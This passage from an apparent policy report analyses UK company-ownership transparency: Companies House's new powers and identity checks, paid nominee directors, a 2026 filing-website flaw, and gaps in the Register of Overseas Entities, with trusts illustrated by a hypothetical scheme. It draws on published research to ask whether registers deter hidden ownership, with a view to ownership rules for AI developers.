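| Integra Group | £302m | £186m | 62% | £602,374 | £233m |
| Maxell | £440m | £229m | 52% | £618,496 | £422m |
| Supermarket Plus | £642m | £330m | 51% | £402,431 | £410m |

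The fifth, Montana & Montana, reported assets ranging from minus £20 million to £194 million. It named PricewaterhouseCoopers as its auditor for several years, but the firm said it had never worked for the company and asked for the accounts to be removed.

Real supermarkets make a few pence of profit on each pound of sales, but these accounts showed 51 pence, and assets that grew a thousandfold in a year, which a simple automatic test would have caught. The accounts were also written in poor English. Investigators feared that the companies would show them to suppliers and lenders to obtain credit. Being on an official register made the accounts more believable, so an unchecked register can help a fraud as well as fail to prevent it.

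The investigation began after Companies House referred the companies to the Insolvency Service. The companies did not co-operate. The court closed them, but the Insolvency Service announced no charges against the person behind them. Companies House's *Collaborating with the Insolvency Service to tackle economic crime* (2025) says that the two agencies now compare directors, addresses and filings to find companies whose owners have tried to disguise the links between them.

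### Querying and removing filings since March 2024

The referral was made under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, whose first powers took effect on 4 March 2024. Companies House can now query a filing, reject it, or remove it if it proves false. Companies must have an appropriate registered office, and a PO box no longer qualifies. If a company uses an address it has no right to, Companies House substitutes its own address and eventually strikes the company off unless the company supplies a proper one.

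In 2024 the registrar used these powers against a series of clones of restaurant companies, removing 965 companies and 2,895 fraudulent appointments. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) gives the totals up to 31 March 2026:

- 151,000 registered office addresses removed;
- 119,000 addresses of directors and other officers removed;
- 95,200 PSC addresses removed;
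- 77,900 incorporation documents redacted because they contained personal data used without consent;
- 22,900 documents removed.

Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) presents these same numbers as totals for a single year, but they almost certainly cover the period since March 2024, because Companies House's *Then and now* (2025) had already reported 82,600 office addresses removed by October 2025. The annual report also counts 26,797 suspicious filings stopped before they reached the register, up from 10,588 the year before. Of these, 9,556 were applications to form a company, compared with 815,280 companies formed that year.

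Most of these corrections concern addresses and stolen personal details, which usually have a victim who can complain, such as a householder who keeps getting a stranger's tax bills. Paul agreed to lend his name, so he will not report that Alder's entry is wrong. The published figures don't show how many false PSCs Companies House has replaced with the real owner.

In March 2026 the registrar discovered that people in one community in Northern Ireland had sold their personal details, which others used to set up fraudulent companies. Because the details were real, the registrar began flagging every application from the area. Mandatory identity checks, which began in November 2025, are meant to make it harder to use someone else's details this way.

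Punishment remains rare. In the year to March 2026, Companies House acted on 157,679 companies, about 3% of the register. It referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service, which opened 19 investigations, and the courts wound up five companies that Companies House had referred. Fines for breaking the new identity rules are capped at £2,000, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026).

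The removal figures also cannot show whether the register has become more accurate, because they do not count the false entries that remain. A rise in removals could mean better detection or more fraud. The National Audit Office's *Reforms to Companies House* describes an ongoing inquiry into whether the reforms have improved the data.

### The case for publishing unchecked data

Global Witness documented many of the register's flaws and still defends it, arguing that the public knows about these flaws only because the data are open. False filings also contain useful facts. Someone who forms many companies needs a name and address for each, and reusing a few is cheaper than finding new ones. Each reuse links one company to another. In 2018 Global Witness found 7,848 companies that shared an owner, officer or registered postcode with a company suspected of money laundering. These links are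 only leads, and a careful evader can avoid creating them by paying for a new name and address each time.

Most of the law enforcement agencies interviewed for the government's review said that the register had made ownership information quicker to obtain, although it had not given them more of it. Banks were divided on how useful it was, and one investment association told its members not to rely on it as their main check.

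Even a duty to disclose that nobody checks may put some people off. Scottish limited partnerships, a type of firm notorious for money laundering, had to start naming their people with significant control (PSCs) in June 2017. By the end of that year, new registrations were 80% below their peak. But the peak was in late 2015, so the rule cannot explain the whole fall. Registrations of similar partnerships not covered by the rule rose slightly.

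Publishing the data on people with significant control (PSC) did little on its own to correct it. Visitors opened the PSC pages about 480,000 times a month in 2017 and 2018, yet Companies House received an average of ten queries a month about PSC entries. The most useful scrutiny came from a handful of people who could download the whole register and search it for patterns. A confidential register of who owns AI developers would prevent this kind of scrutiny, as would a public one that allowed only one search at a time.

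Outsiders with the full data can still fail to find the owner. In 2015 Global Witness reported that four UK companies, all controlled by one company in the British Virgin Islands, had bought London property worth £147 million, much of it on Baker Street. When Global Witness looked them up on the new register in May 2018, the companies had changed hands, and three of the four stated that they had no person with significant control (PSC).

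## Identity checks for UK company directors and the use of stand-ins

Since 18 November 2025, Companies House has required directors and people with significant control (PSCs) to prove their identity. This should stop people from forming companies in the names of ministers, as Kevin Brewer did, or of invented people. It is much less effective against Marta Kovac, because her nominee, Paul Reyes, is a real person with a genuine passport.

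### How directors and owners prove their identity

Under the enforcement policy of Companies House (2025), a person who has passed the identity check must also have their personal code linked to a particular role in a statement to the registrar. The code has 11 digits, and someone who is both a director and a person with significant control (PSC) may need to enter it once for each role, according to *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026), a notice from the accountants' professional body ICAEW.

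People can get a code in two ways. Most use GOV.UK One Login, an account that gives access to more than 110 government services (Companies House, 2025). This route is free. People in the UK without a suitable document can go to certain Post Offices instead (Blick Rothenberg, *Mandatory identity verification for Companies House*). The other route is through an authorised agent, such as an accountant, who checks the client's identity in place of the state. By 31 March 2026 Companies House had issued 3.81 million codes, and agents had checked 783,000 people, about a fifth of the total.

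The deadlines depend on the role. Many are tied to the company's confirmation statement, an annual filing in which the company confirms its details are up to date.

| Role | When the person must verify |
|---|---|
| New director | Before the appointment, or before the company forms |
| New PSC | Within 14 days |
| Existing director | When the company files its first confirmation statement due after the rule took effect, so by mid-November 2026 at the latest |
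| Existing PSC who is also a director | Within 14 days of the confirmation statement's due date |
| Existing PSC who is not a director | Within 14 days from the first day of their birth month |

The government notice *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* gives the last deadline. An owner born in March, for example, had until mid-March 2026.

A company can start trading before its owner has verified their identity, although its directors must verify from the start. The registrar can also extend the deadline for a person with significant control (PSC) by up to 14 days, and an examiner reviews the request only after two online extensions. A new company could apparently have an unverified owner for six weeks without anyone missing a deadline.

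Paul can front Alder Ltd under these rules by scanning his passport, receiving a code and entering it twice, once as director and once as person with significant control (PSC). Companies House has then confirmed that he is Paul Reyes, but its only evidence that he controls Alder is his own statement.

The code could still help expose people who front many companies, because it gives each person a unique number, which the old register did not. If Paul now fronts 30 companies, he has to use the same code for all of them, so Companies House can count them.

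### Compliance, warning letters and fines in the first year

*Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that by 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. A week later, *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) put compliance at around 90% of live companies. There are about five million live companies, so a rate of 88.1% means roughly 600,000 had not complied.

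The registrar had also verified 12.18 million appointments. An appointment is a single role, so a person with ten directorships counts ten times. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and found 14,000 wrong addresses for PSCs. The register is now more accurate in these respects, whether or not the checks have reduced crime.

The headline percentage probably leaves out owners who are not directors, because their deadlines depend on their birthdays rather than the confirmation statement. In May 2026, 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default, according to figures Spotlight on Corruption obtained through a freedom of information request. Companies House had sent 983,000 warning letters by then. The number of letters equals almost a fifth of the number of companies on the register, but some companies probably had more than one person in default.

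Many of the recipients may not have heard of the rule. In early 2026, 23% of senior business decision-makers surveyed knew nothing about the changes to company law.

The Insolvency Service brought its first prosecutions under the new rules in September 2026. A London magistrates' court fined three directors of two companies £80, £166 and £307, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). With costs and a surcharge, the totals came to £197, £317 and £515. The largest fine went to a man who had verified his own identity but had let a fellow director carry on unverified. The other two had verified late, one of them shortly before appearing in court. The court also convicted all three over their companies' late confirmation statements.

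The Insolvency Service did not accuse any of them of hiding an owner. Prosecutions like these put pressure on people who ignore the rule. Companies House says its enforcement has since led to disqualifications too, and it plans to mark overdue cases on the public register. But Paul verified on time, so he won't get a warning letter or a note against his name.

### The fall in new companies

At first the checks seemed to have sharply reduced the number of new companies. City AM's *New Companies House ID rule triggers 30 per cent slump in registrations*, citing The Times, reported that weekly formations had dropped by about 30%, from 18,199 in the week before the rule took effect to fewer than 13,000 in each of the five weeks before Christmas.

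The choice of starting week exaggerates the fall, because anyone who wanted to avoid the check, or just the bother of it, had a reason to form a company before 18 November. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK July to September 2025* reports 215,982 formations in that quarter, or about 16,400 a week. Formations may also slow at the end of the year. In the last quarter of 2024, a year before the checks, they averaged about 13,800 a week, and a week with 13,000 formations is only 6% below that.

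Comparing whole quarters with the same quarter a year earlier removes most of the seasonal effect.

| Quarter | Companies formed | A year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 215,982 | 191,683 | +12.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 184,888 | 181,261 | +2.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 204,612 | 211,112 | −3.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 192,287 | 209,798 | −8.3% |

Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK October to December 2025* (2026) shows a small rise in company formations over the quarter. The identity checks began about halfway through, with a rush of formations before they started and a slump afterwards. If there were fewer than 13,000 formations a week afterwards, there must have been more than about 15,000 a week before.

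Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026* (2026) shows formations 3.08% lower than a year earlier, about a tenth of the fall reported in the headlines. Companies House raised its formation fees on 1 February, which distorts this quarter's figure too. Some founders probably registered in January to avoid the increase, and the higher fee may have put others off afterwards.

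The largest drop in company formations came in the first full quarter with both the checks and the higher fees (Companies House, *Incorporated companies in the UK*, 2026). The comparison is a little less exact because Companies House had changed how it compiles the figures by then and its online services were down for several days in June, though June still had more formations than May.

Higher fees could explain a drop of this size. Companies House had already raised its fees in May 2024, and formations fell by 10.0% in the financial year to March 2025, according to its *Companies register activities April 2024 to March 2025*. Identity checks were not yet compulsory, although the registrar's new powers to reject filings, which started two months before the fee rise, may have contributed. In *Less companies being formed in UK since price hike*, the formation agent 1st Formations reports noticing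 a dip within a month of the fee rise, especially among overseas customers.

The checks may therefore account for most of the 8.3% fall or very little of it. Their effect could even be larger than the fall, since formations were growing quickly in the summer of 2025 and might have kept growing without the checks. The totals also do not show who stayed away. Graham Barrow, an investigator who specialises in company filings, welcomed the fall because he thinks many of the earlier companies were worthless, but some of the missing founders may have been honest people who postponed the paperwork.

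### Donna and the offer of £450 a company

In February 2025, before the checks became compulsory, the non-profit group Tax Policy Associates predicted that fraudsters would respond by hiring real people. It said they mostly used invented directors at the time, who were cheaper and easier to arrange. An identity check makes an invented director much harder to register but has no effect on a hired one. The group's *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) illustrates the prediction with a woman it calls Donna.

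Donna advertised work on Facebook that paid £450 each time, up to four times, and dozens of people asked to take part. Each time, they would become the first director and shareholder of a new company. Few of them seem to have understood this, and one woman asked in the comments, "Have I done this" (Tax Policy Associates, 2023).

Donna had acted as a stand-in herself. One of her companies was formed on 23 January 2017 with £1 of capital, and she resigned as director on 25 April. In August the company reported that a woman living in the Philippines had been its director since 24 March. It did not report until February 2018 that the same woman had also been its person with significant control (PSC) since that date, so the register was more than ten months late in naming even the second stand-in as PSC. The company dissolved in March 2019.

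Tax Policy Associates says this happened 23 times. The software it used to trace her appointments listed nine as certain and 14 as possible, so the true number may be lower.

The companies were part of a type of tax fraud that uses thousands of tiny companies, known as mini umbrella companies, to claim tax incentives meant for small employers. The tax authority had tried to stop it by limiting the incentives to companies with UK directors. The organisers then hired people like Donna to satisfy the rule at first, and later replaced them with directors in the Philippines, who cost less and were harder to trace. A BBC investigation in 2021 had already found more than 48,000 such companies and over 40,000 people recruited from the Philippines to front them, according to Professional Passport's *BBC report highlights sham mini umbrella companies*.

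Another woman, Kelly, replied to Donna's advertisement in March 2023. Within weeks she was a director of at least four companies, with appointments on 28 April and 1, 2 and 3 May. Their filings also named her as the person with significant control (PSC). By mid-October directors in the Philippines had replaced her in all four.

Donna and Kelly would both have passed an identity check. Tax Policy Associates believes that neither knew about the tax fraud, but each had declared that she controlled companies that someone else was running. Making a false declaration like this is a crime if done knowingly or recklessly. The group wants Companies House to make new directors type out a warning about nominees, because people tick boxes without reading them. It also wants well-publicised prosecutions of people like Donna.

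Prosecution would be a poor answer if the stand-in does not understand the arrangement. One reader of the article wrote about an acquaintance with a learning disability who the reader believed was being used this way. An elderly person who signs whatever a relative or carer gives them could be used as a director and would also pass the check. Companies House offers one-to-one help to people who find verification difficult, and works with charities, key workers and people who hold a power of attorney. Many honest directors need that help, but Companies House cannot tell from it whether the helper is the one who wants the company.

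### Signs of a switch to hired directors

There is some thin evidence that the predicted switch has happened. Barrow told The Times around the turn of the year that he was seeing more "paid-for proxy directors". He knows the register well, but City AM's account of his remarks gives no numbers. Companies House lists "front directors" among the common forms of abuse in its June 2026 report, and promised in its business plan (Companies House, 2026) to act against those who hide behind them. Neither document compares the number of hired directors before and after November 2025.

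Such a comparison matters because hired directors were common before the checks. IBTimes UK's *£2.2bn Tax Dodge Scandal* describes an undercover BBC investigation of people paid £250 to £300 a month to pose as directors of more than 100 mini-marts, barbershops and car washes. The article appeared on 5 November 2025, almost two weeks before the deadline. Finding hired directors in 2026 therefore does not show that they have become more common. The same applies to the people in Northern Ireland whose personal details others had bought and used to form companies.

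Companies House accepted 18,500 changes of director in the week before the checks began, 68% more than at the same time in 2024, and 15,300 changes of person with significant control (PSC), up 62%. Fraudsters replacing invented directors with real ones could have caused this rise, but so could honest companies correcting out-of-date entries after the reminder. Companies also filed 139,000 applications to close between the deadline and the end of March, a rise of 24%, which may include abandoned frauds and companies their owners no longer needed.

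A switch is likely because the checks made only one of the two methods harder, but none of this evidence shows how large the switch is. Companies House could use the personal codes to help measure it, by counting how many companies each code is attached to and how often a newly verified director resigns within a few months in favour of someone abroad.

Fraudsters might also use foreign directors from the start instead of British stand-ins. In February 2025, Tax Policy Associates thought this less attractive because a foreign director makes a supposedly British business look suspicious. In a later analysis, it expected the checks to give fraudsters a "powerful incentive" to use foreign directors, because the UK authorities can rarely reach anyone abroad.

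Tax Policy Associates' *UK companies with no UK director* is based on a random sample of 209,431 active companies. Of these, 17.8% had no director in the UK, which implies about 900,000 such companies in all. Companies House had replaced a false address with its own for 1.2% of the companies with only foreign directors and 0.07% of the rest, a ratio of about 17 to one.

The ratio probably exaggerates the difference in fraud. A company needs a UK address, and a founder abroad is more likely than a British one to borrow somebody else's. A British fraudster with a real office would not appear in the count. Using a stricter test with three replaced addresses, Barrow found 51,910 suspect companies, of which 30,662 had only foreign directors. From this, the group calculated that such companies are about six times as likely to be fraudulent. Even on the first measure, almost 99% of companies with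 only foreign directors had no false address.

Some countries, including Australia, Canada and Singapore, require companies to have a local director. A similar rule in Britain might create more work for people like Donna, whom the organisers hired because a tax rule called for UK directors. Tax Policy Associates proposes letting companies instead appoint a regulated UK agent, who would be responsible for the accuracy of their filings. An agent would risk losing its business if the filings were false, but the rule would still depend on someone supervising the agents.

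### Authorised agents

Companies House already depends on agents for about a fifth of its identity checks. These agents must be based in the UK and have a British anti-money-laundering supervisor. These rules are an improvement on the lax checks that Sharman and his colleagues found when they emailed company sellers, but agents still have an incentive to please the customers who pay them, and a fraudster with a forged passport needs to find only one agent who is careless or dishonest.

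The registrar can suspend or remove agents that fail in their duties. By 31 March 2026 it had suspended 74 and removed 56, but it does not report how many people these agents had verified. It lists complicit agents as a common form of abuse. A bad agent could be responsible for thousands of codes that look the same as any others.

In one recent case, three connected firms helped register more than 11,000 UK companies for overseas clients, mostly in China, without making any anti-money-laundering checks. Many of the companies used a single address, where the post piled up. More than half of the companies have since faced action from Companies House, and the High Court has shut down the three firms. The firms had never registered with their supervisor, the tax authority, so they could not have become authorised agents. But they could have sent their clients to One Login, where each client with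 a genuine passport would have received a code.

### What 90% compliance says about abuse

Suppose that 2% of the UK's roughly 5 million companies, or 100,000, exist for abusive purposes, and that 90% of all companies comply with the identity rules. The 2% is only an assumption. Anywhere from none to all of the abusive companies could then pass the check, perhaps by using hired directors.

| | All abusive companies pass | All abusive companies fail |
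|---|---|---|
| Companies that comply | 4,500,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Abusive companies among them | 100,000 (2.2%) | 0 |
| Companies that do not comply | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Abusive companies among them | 0 | 100,000 (20%) |
| Compliance among honest companies | 89.8% | 91.8% |

Both cases produce the same 90%. The share of honest companies that comply differs by two percentage points, but nobody can observe that difference without knowing which companies are honest. The gap is even smaller if abuse is rarer. The false addresses that Tax Policy Associates counted imply that abuse involves at least about 0.3% of active companies.

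In general, the overall compliance rate is *c* = *ax* + (1 − *a*)*h*, where *a* is the share of companies that are abusive, *x* is the share of those that comply, and *h* is the compliance rate of honest companies. Companies House publishes *c*, but it would also need *a* and *h* to work out *x*, which is the number that matters for crime.

Higher compliance would not mean that the abusers had gone. If 99% of companies complied, only 50,000 would not have, so at least half of the 100,000 abusive companies would have passed the check. At 100% compliance, all of them would have passed. Full compliance would still be useful, because investigators would have a real person to question at every company.

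If every abusive company fails the check, one in five of the companies that ignore the warning letters is abusive, and those companies are worth investigators' time. If all the abusive companies pass, the letters go only to companies that forgot to do the check, and investigators should look for abuse among the companies that complied.

A random sample could help tell the two apart. Among 1,000 compliant companies, investigators would expect to find about 22 abusive ones in the first case and none in the second. They would have to check who controls each company by following the money and asking the director how the business works. That is expensive, but much less so than five million investigations. The regular statistics that Companies House (2026) announced in January cover only how many appointments comply.

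### Gaps in coverage and the website flaw

The identity rules do not yet cover everyone behind a company. Requirements will come later for companies that act as directors of other companies, companies that are members of limited liability partnerships, the officers of corporate PSCs, and limited partnerships, which have lighter disclosure rules than companies. In June 2026 Spotlight on Corruption complained that the government had given no timeline for any of these. Marta could use such gaps to add a layer to her structure without finding another person to pass an identity check.

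People who file documents for a company do not have to prove their identity yet. The government has already moved the start date for this requirement, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Identity verification* (2026). Eventually only authorised agents will be able to file on behalf of other businesses. Until then, the register may show a verified director's name next to accounts filed by someone whose identity has not been checked.

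This gap became more worrying in March 2026, when John Hewitt of the corporate service provider Ghost Mail found a flaw in the Companies House filing website. PQ Magazine's *Companies House flaw exposed* reports that a user could get into another company's account by pressing the "back" key at a particular moment. ICAEW's *Companies House data glitch* reports that Hewitt could not reach Companies House, so he told Dan Neidle of Tax Policy Associates, who reproduced the flaw.

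*Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (Neidle, 2026) reported on 13 March that the private dashboard of any of the five million registered companies had been open to intruders for five months. Companies House shut the filing service that afternoon and reopened it three days later. It confirmed that users could have seen directors' home addresses, full dates of birth and company email addresses, and might have been able to file accounts or change directors at other people's companies. It said nobody could have altered existing documents, and no passwords or passport data had leaked.

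Companies House said that only logged-in users with an authorised code could have exploited the flaw, and only for one company at a time. But anyone who ran a company could have had a login. After 18 November, an intruder should still have needed a verified person's code to install a new director, but would not have needed one to file false accounts.

The flaw dated from an October 2025 update that connected the filing service to One Login, the login people use to verify their identity, according to *Companies House WebFiling security breach* by the accountants' body ACCA. Companies House had received no reports of misuse by 18 March. It emailed every company to ask it to check its record, but the owner of a small or dormant company may never have looked.

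## Foreign companies that own UK property, and the trusts behind them

A company formed in Jersey or the British Virgin Islands can own a house in London without joining the UK company register, so the identity checks on British companies do not apply to it. In March 2022 Parliament created a separate public list for such companies, the Register of Overseas Entities. Prime Minister David Cameron had announced the idea in 2016, but later governments neglected it until Russia invaded Ukraine. Ministers then wanted to find property owned by Russians under sanctions, and the bill became law just over two weeks after they introduced it.

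### Registering in order to buy or sell

Foreign companies and other legal entities must register with Companies House before they buy land in the UK. Those that already owned land in England or Wales had until 31 January 2023 to register. The law exempts purchases made before 1999, because the Land Registry, which records who owns land, did not then ask companies where they were incorporated.

A foreign company has to name its beneficial owners under much the same tests as a British one. It only has to update its entry once a year, so a new owner can stay off the register for most of a year. A regulated professional in the UK has to verify the details. *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) points out that this verification checks the identity of the named owners but not whether they control the company. It also does not cover a company's statement that it has no beneficial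 owner.

The main sanction, which requires no prosecution, is that an unregistered foreign company cannot obtain legal title to land it buys or sell land it already owns. The company also risks fines of up to £2,500 a day, and the people responsible risk up to five years in prison. Companies that sold land after 28 February 2022 but before the registration deadline still had to report their owners.

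An owner can get round the block on sales by selling the company instead of the house. The company remains the registered owner, so the Land Registry has no transaction to refuse. *Why hide?*, a set of slides by Inkley and Surak from early 2024, mentions this kind of sale as a way to avoid property taxes.

### Matching companies to 152,000 properties

Advani and colleagues tested the register a year after it opened. The Land Registry publishes a list of land held by foreign companies, and Companies House publishes the register, but the two did not use a common company number. The researchers therefore matched companies by name, using software that tolerates small differences in spelling. They then searched by hand for a random sample of 100 unmatched companies and found 13 that the software had missed.

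A property passed their test if a member of the public could identify at least one person who benefits from it and rule out any undisclosed beneficiaries. Properties of stock-market companies and public bodies could pass too. Of the 152,000 properties that foreign companies held in England and Wales, 29% passed. Essential information was missing or closed to the public for the other 71%, about 109,000 properties.

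| Situation | Properties | What the public may be unable to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A trust is involved | at least 69,000 | Who funded the trust and who benefits |
| The named owner is another company | 69,000 | Who is behind that company |
| The company is not on the register | 15,000 | Anything about its owners |
| The company reports no beneficial owner | 11,000 | Who holds the shares |
| The company reports only people with control | 7,300 | Who profits |
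| A partnership is involved | at least 2,400 | Whether there are silent partners |

The rows overlap heavily because a company that acts as a trustee counts in the first two. Naming another company is legitimate if that company discloses its own owners elsewhere. But about 3,700 companies named another company on the same register, and in 77% of these cases the second entry did not lead to valid information either.

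The companies that reported no beneficial owner may have told the truth, if none of their shareholders held more than the 25% threshold. Advani and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold to 5%, so that an evader would need more than 20 shareholders to keep every stake below it.

Government agencies could see more than the public, but even law enforcement did not know the true owners of 35% of the properties, or 54,000, according to LSE's press release on the study, *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* (2023). The paper itself gives a figure of 31% because it uses a more lenient test, which is met if the company's owners are known, even if somebody else benefits from the property.

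### How much of the secrecy was lawful

The press release attributes 87% of the hidden cases to the government's choices about what the law should cover, and only 6% to 9% to rule-breaking. These percentages have different bases. In the paper, the 6% to 9% is a share of all 152,000 properties. Between 9,000 and 13,000 of them belonged to companies that had apparently failed to register in breach of the law. These make up 8% to 12% of the hidden properties. Poor matches and outdated records explain the rest of the unregistered group.

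The 87% figure seems to count as lawful every property except the 15,000 whose company the researchers could not find on the register. It therefore includes any property whose company made a false entry, because the researchers had no way to detect those. The owners of about 8,000 properties had named a company with no apparent legal right to be listed as a beneficial owner. If all of those entries broke the law and none of the properties were among the 15,000, the lawful share would fall to about 79%.

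The main finding still holds after this correction. About 54,000 properties, half of those whose owners were hidden, belonged to companies that had openly declared a trustee as their owner. By law, these companies had to give the details of the trust to Companies House, which had to keep them from the public. If every company had registered as required, the owners of at most 13,000 more properties would have been revealed.

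Rule-breaking was probably rare partly because people could hide lawfully behind a trust, so they had little reason to risk prison by making a false declaration. Some might take that risk if Parliament closed the lawful route. Even so, whoever drafts an ownership rule for AI developers should decide early whether "owner" includes the people behind a trust, since heavier fines cannot make a company disclose information the law does not require.

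### One house and several kinds of trust

Suppose Birch Holdings, the foreign company in Marta Kovac's scheme, buys a house in London. A trust company, Cedar Trustees, holds the shares in Birch for the benefit of Marta's children, and Marta supplied the money. The Land Registry names Birch as the owner of the house. The Register of Overseas Entities shows different information depending on what kind of company Cedar is.

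If Cedar is a regulated trust company, Birch names it as the beneficial owner and states that Cedar is acting as a trustee. Birch also gives Companies House the names of Marta and her children. In 2023 Companies House, the tax authority and the police could see those names, but a journalist could trace ownership only as far as Cedar. Cedar may manage hundreds of trusts, and its own shareholders have no claim on the house.

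Marta might instead set up Cedar as an unregulated private company just to run this one trust. Under the original rules, Birch had to name the shareholders of such a trustee instead of the trustee itself. If Paul Reyes owned Cedar, the register would have listed him as the beneficial owner, with no mention of a trust. Advani and colleagues consider this worse than a blank entry, because a blank would at least alert the reader. They could not count these cases because nothing in the data distinguishes Paul from a real owner.

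In a third arrangement, Birch is the trustee and holds the house directly for the children. It had to report only its own shareholders. The tax authority keeps a separate register of trusts, but a foreign trust that owed no UK tax had to join it only if it had acquired UK property since October 2020. Advani and colleagues found about 700 companies with words such as "trustee" or "nominee" in their names, which together held 18,000 properties. They estimate that no part of government had the trust details for 17,000 of these properties. The count excludes trustee companies with ordinary names.

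The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 narrowed the second and third routes. Unregulated trust companies now count as registrable owners and must supply the trust's details, and a company that holds land as a nominee must name the person it holds the land for. Inkley and Surak doubt the Act will expose unregulated trusts and think it may encourage them. They found that companies from Hong Kong, the Seychelles, Cyprus and Panama were unusually likely to name an individual owner, although leaked files suggest that these places attract more corrupt clients. Some of those individuals may be in Paul's position.

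A later count by Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025), in *The End of Londongrad?*, supports this. They followed each chain of companies on the register until it reached a person or a British company, or could be traced no further. Among companies from tax havens, 73% of chains reached a person or a British company, compared with 66% among companies from elsewhere. When the researchers excluded likely nominees and people who appeared only behind a trust or nominee company, the share fell to 42% for tax havens but only to 65% for other places. Their method is crude because it treats everyone with an address in a tax haven as a nominee, including people who really live in Jersey and own a flat in London.

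Marta could also put a British company between Birch and the trustee. Birch would then name the British company, which would not have to report the trust's details to Companies House. In February 2026, the UK government answered a parliamentary committee's question about such trusts by pointing to the test of significant influence or control over a trust. Marta's children do not meet that test.

### Purchases after the register was announced

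Existing owners could hide behind trusts, but the register might still have put off new buyers. To find out, Collin and colleagues compared property purchases by companies from 53 tax havens with purchases by companies from 81 other places, month by month from 2020 to the end of 2023. All of these companies had to register. The researchers assumed that buyers who used tax havens cared more about secrecy and would therefore react more strongly. Their model is

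*P*ᵢₜ = *β* × *Haven*ᵢ × *Post*ₜ + *θ*ᵢ + *γ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *P* measures purchases by companies from place *i* in month *t*. *Haven* equals 1 for a tax haven, and *Post* equals 1 from February 2022, when the government revived the bill. The term *θ* accounts for lasting differences between places, *γ* accounts for whatever affected all buyers in a given month, such as interest rates, and *ε* is the error term. The coefficient *β* is the change in tax havens minus the change elsewhere. For example, if the chance of a purchase fell from 60% to 50% in havens and from 40% to 36% elsewhere, *β* would be −6 percentage points.

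The estimate to use for the fall in the monthly chance of any purchase is 5.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10. It is based on data for the whole of 2023. An older figure of about 13 points, which Inkley and Surak cite from a 2022 draft, is still in circulation. In the next version, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2023) put the fall at 12 points, but they called their findings preliminary because the Land Registry records many purchases late.

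The size of the effect in pounds is very uncertain. The main estimate implies that companies from tax havens bought £5.6 billion less property by the end of 2023 than they otherwise would have. The figure is £550 million if Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands, which account for about 80% of the value of purchases, are excluded.

Most existing owners kept their properties. By the researchers' count, which is higher than Advani and colleagues', companies in tax havens held about 179,000 properties at the time of the invasion and 173,000 at the end of the study. Sales did not change significantly. Holdings tended to fall less in the havens whose companies disclosed the fewest real people, as one would expect if owners who could stay hidden saw no need to sell. Inkley and Surak similarly found that owners whose properties appeared in the Panama and Pandora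 Papers, two large leaks of offshore records, sold them at about the same rate as owners of comparable properties.

The most obvious rival explanation is the invasion of Ukraine, since sanctions and a weak rouble also kept Russian buyers away. Purchases did fall faster from the havens that Russians favoured. Collin and colleagues therefore removed these havens from the analysis one at a time, starting with the most popular, and for most measures the fall remained statistically significant until they had removed between 10 and 13. Sanctions on Russians are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the data could look much the same if banks and lawyers became warier of every secretive client after the invasion.

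Deterred buyers might also have bought property by other means. The researchers found no consistent rise in purchases by suspicious British companies in the areas that haven companies had favoured, but their data leave out sales between individuals. If Marta had given a cousin the money to buy a house from another individual, the data would have missed the purchase, and the register would have appeared to have deterred her.

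### American orders to identify cash buyers

An earlier American policy had no such effect. Until 2016, a shell company could buy a home in the United States fairly anonymously if it paid cash, because nobody involved in the sale had to report who owned the company. That year the Treasury began issuing Geographic Targeting Orders, first for Manhattan and Miami and eventually for 21 counties. The orders required companies buying homes above a certain price without a loan to reveal their beneficial owners. The reports went confidentially to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit.

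Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi also studied these orders in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (2022), using 39 million property transactions from 2014 to 2019. Because the orders reached different counties at different times, the researchers could compare counties that were covered with counties that were not yet covered. They found no overall change in cash purchases by companies and little sign that buyers had switched to other kinds of purchase. In a summary of the work, Szakonyi and Hollenbach blame the lack of change on the absence of visible enforcement and of any check on the reported owners.

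Collin and colleagues think the British policy worked better partly because its register is public. People searched it more than 400,000 times in its first nine months, and journalists have used it in dozens of investigations. FinCEN published none of its data and rarely shared them with other agencies. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers say they cannot test it directly. The two policies also differed in other ways. A buyer who ignored the British rule could not get title to the property, which may have mattered more than public access.

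Another difference is that the British study could separate tax havens from other places, while the American researchers could not single out the buyers who had most to hide. In the American data, 99.5% of companies gave a US address, according to a summary by the EU Tax Observatory. If 5% of the companies that paid cash were hiding illicit owners and half of those stopped buying, total purchases would fall by only 2.5%, which is easy to miss. The American result is therefore weak evidence that confidential reporting deters nobody, though it makes a large effect on the market unlikely.

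### Access to trust information since 2025

In 2023 Lord Agnew, a former minister who had resigned over the government's slow progress against fraud and corruption, proposed publishing the trust information that Companies House already held. The House of Lords agreed, but the government did not. *UK government consults on access to trust data amid allegations of ‘gaps’* (Watson, 2024) reports that Kevin Hollinrake, the minister responsible, objected that companies had supplied the information believing it would stay private, and that publishing it might lead to a legal challenge.

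The government has also argued that most trusts are family arrangements and that many exist for children or vulnerable people. In February 2025 a minister told the Lords that confidentiality protected people who used trusts for legitimate reasons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Register of Overseas Entities (Protection and Trusts) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). Public access also carries a legal risk. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down unrestricted public access to ownership registers on privacy grounds. That ruling does not bind the UK's present rules, but the European Convention on Human Rights also protects private life.

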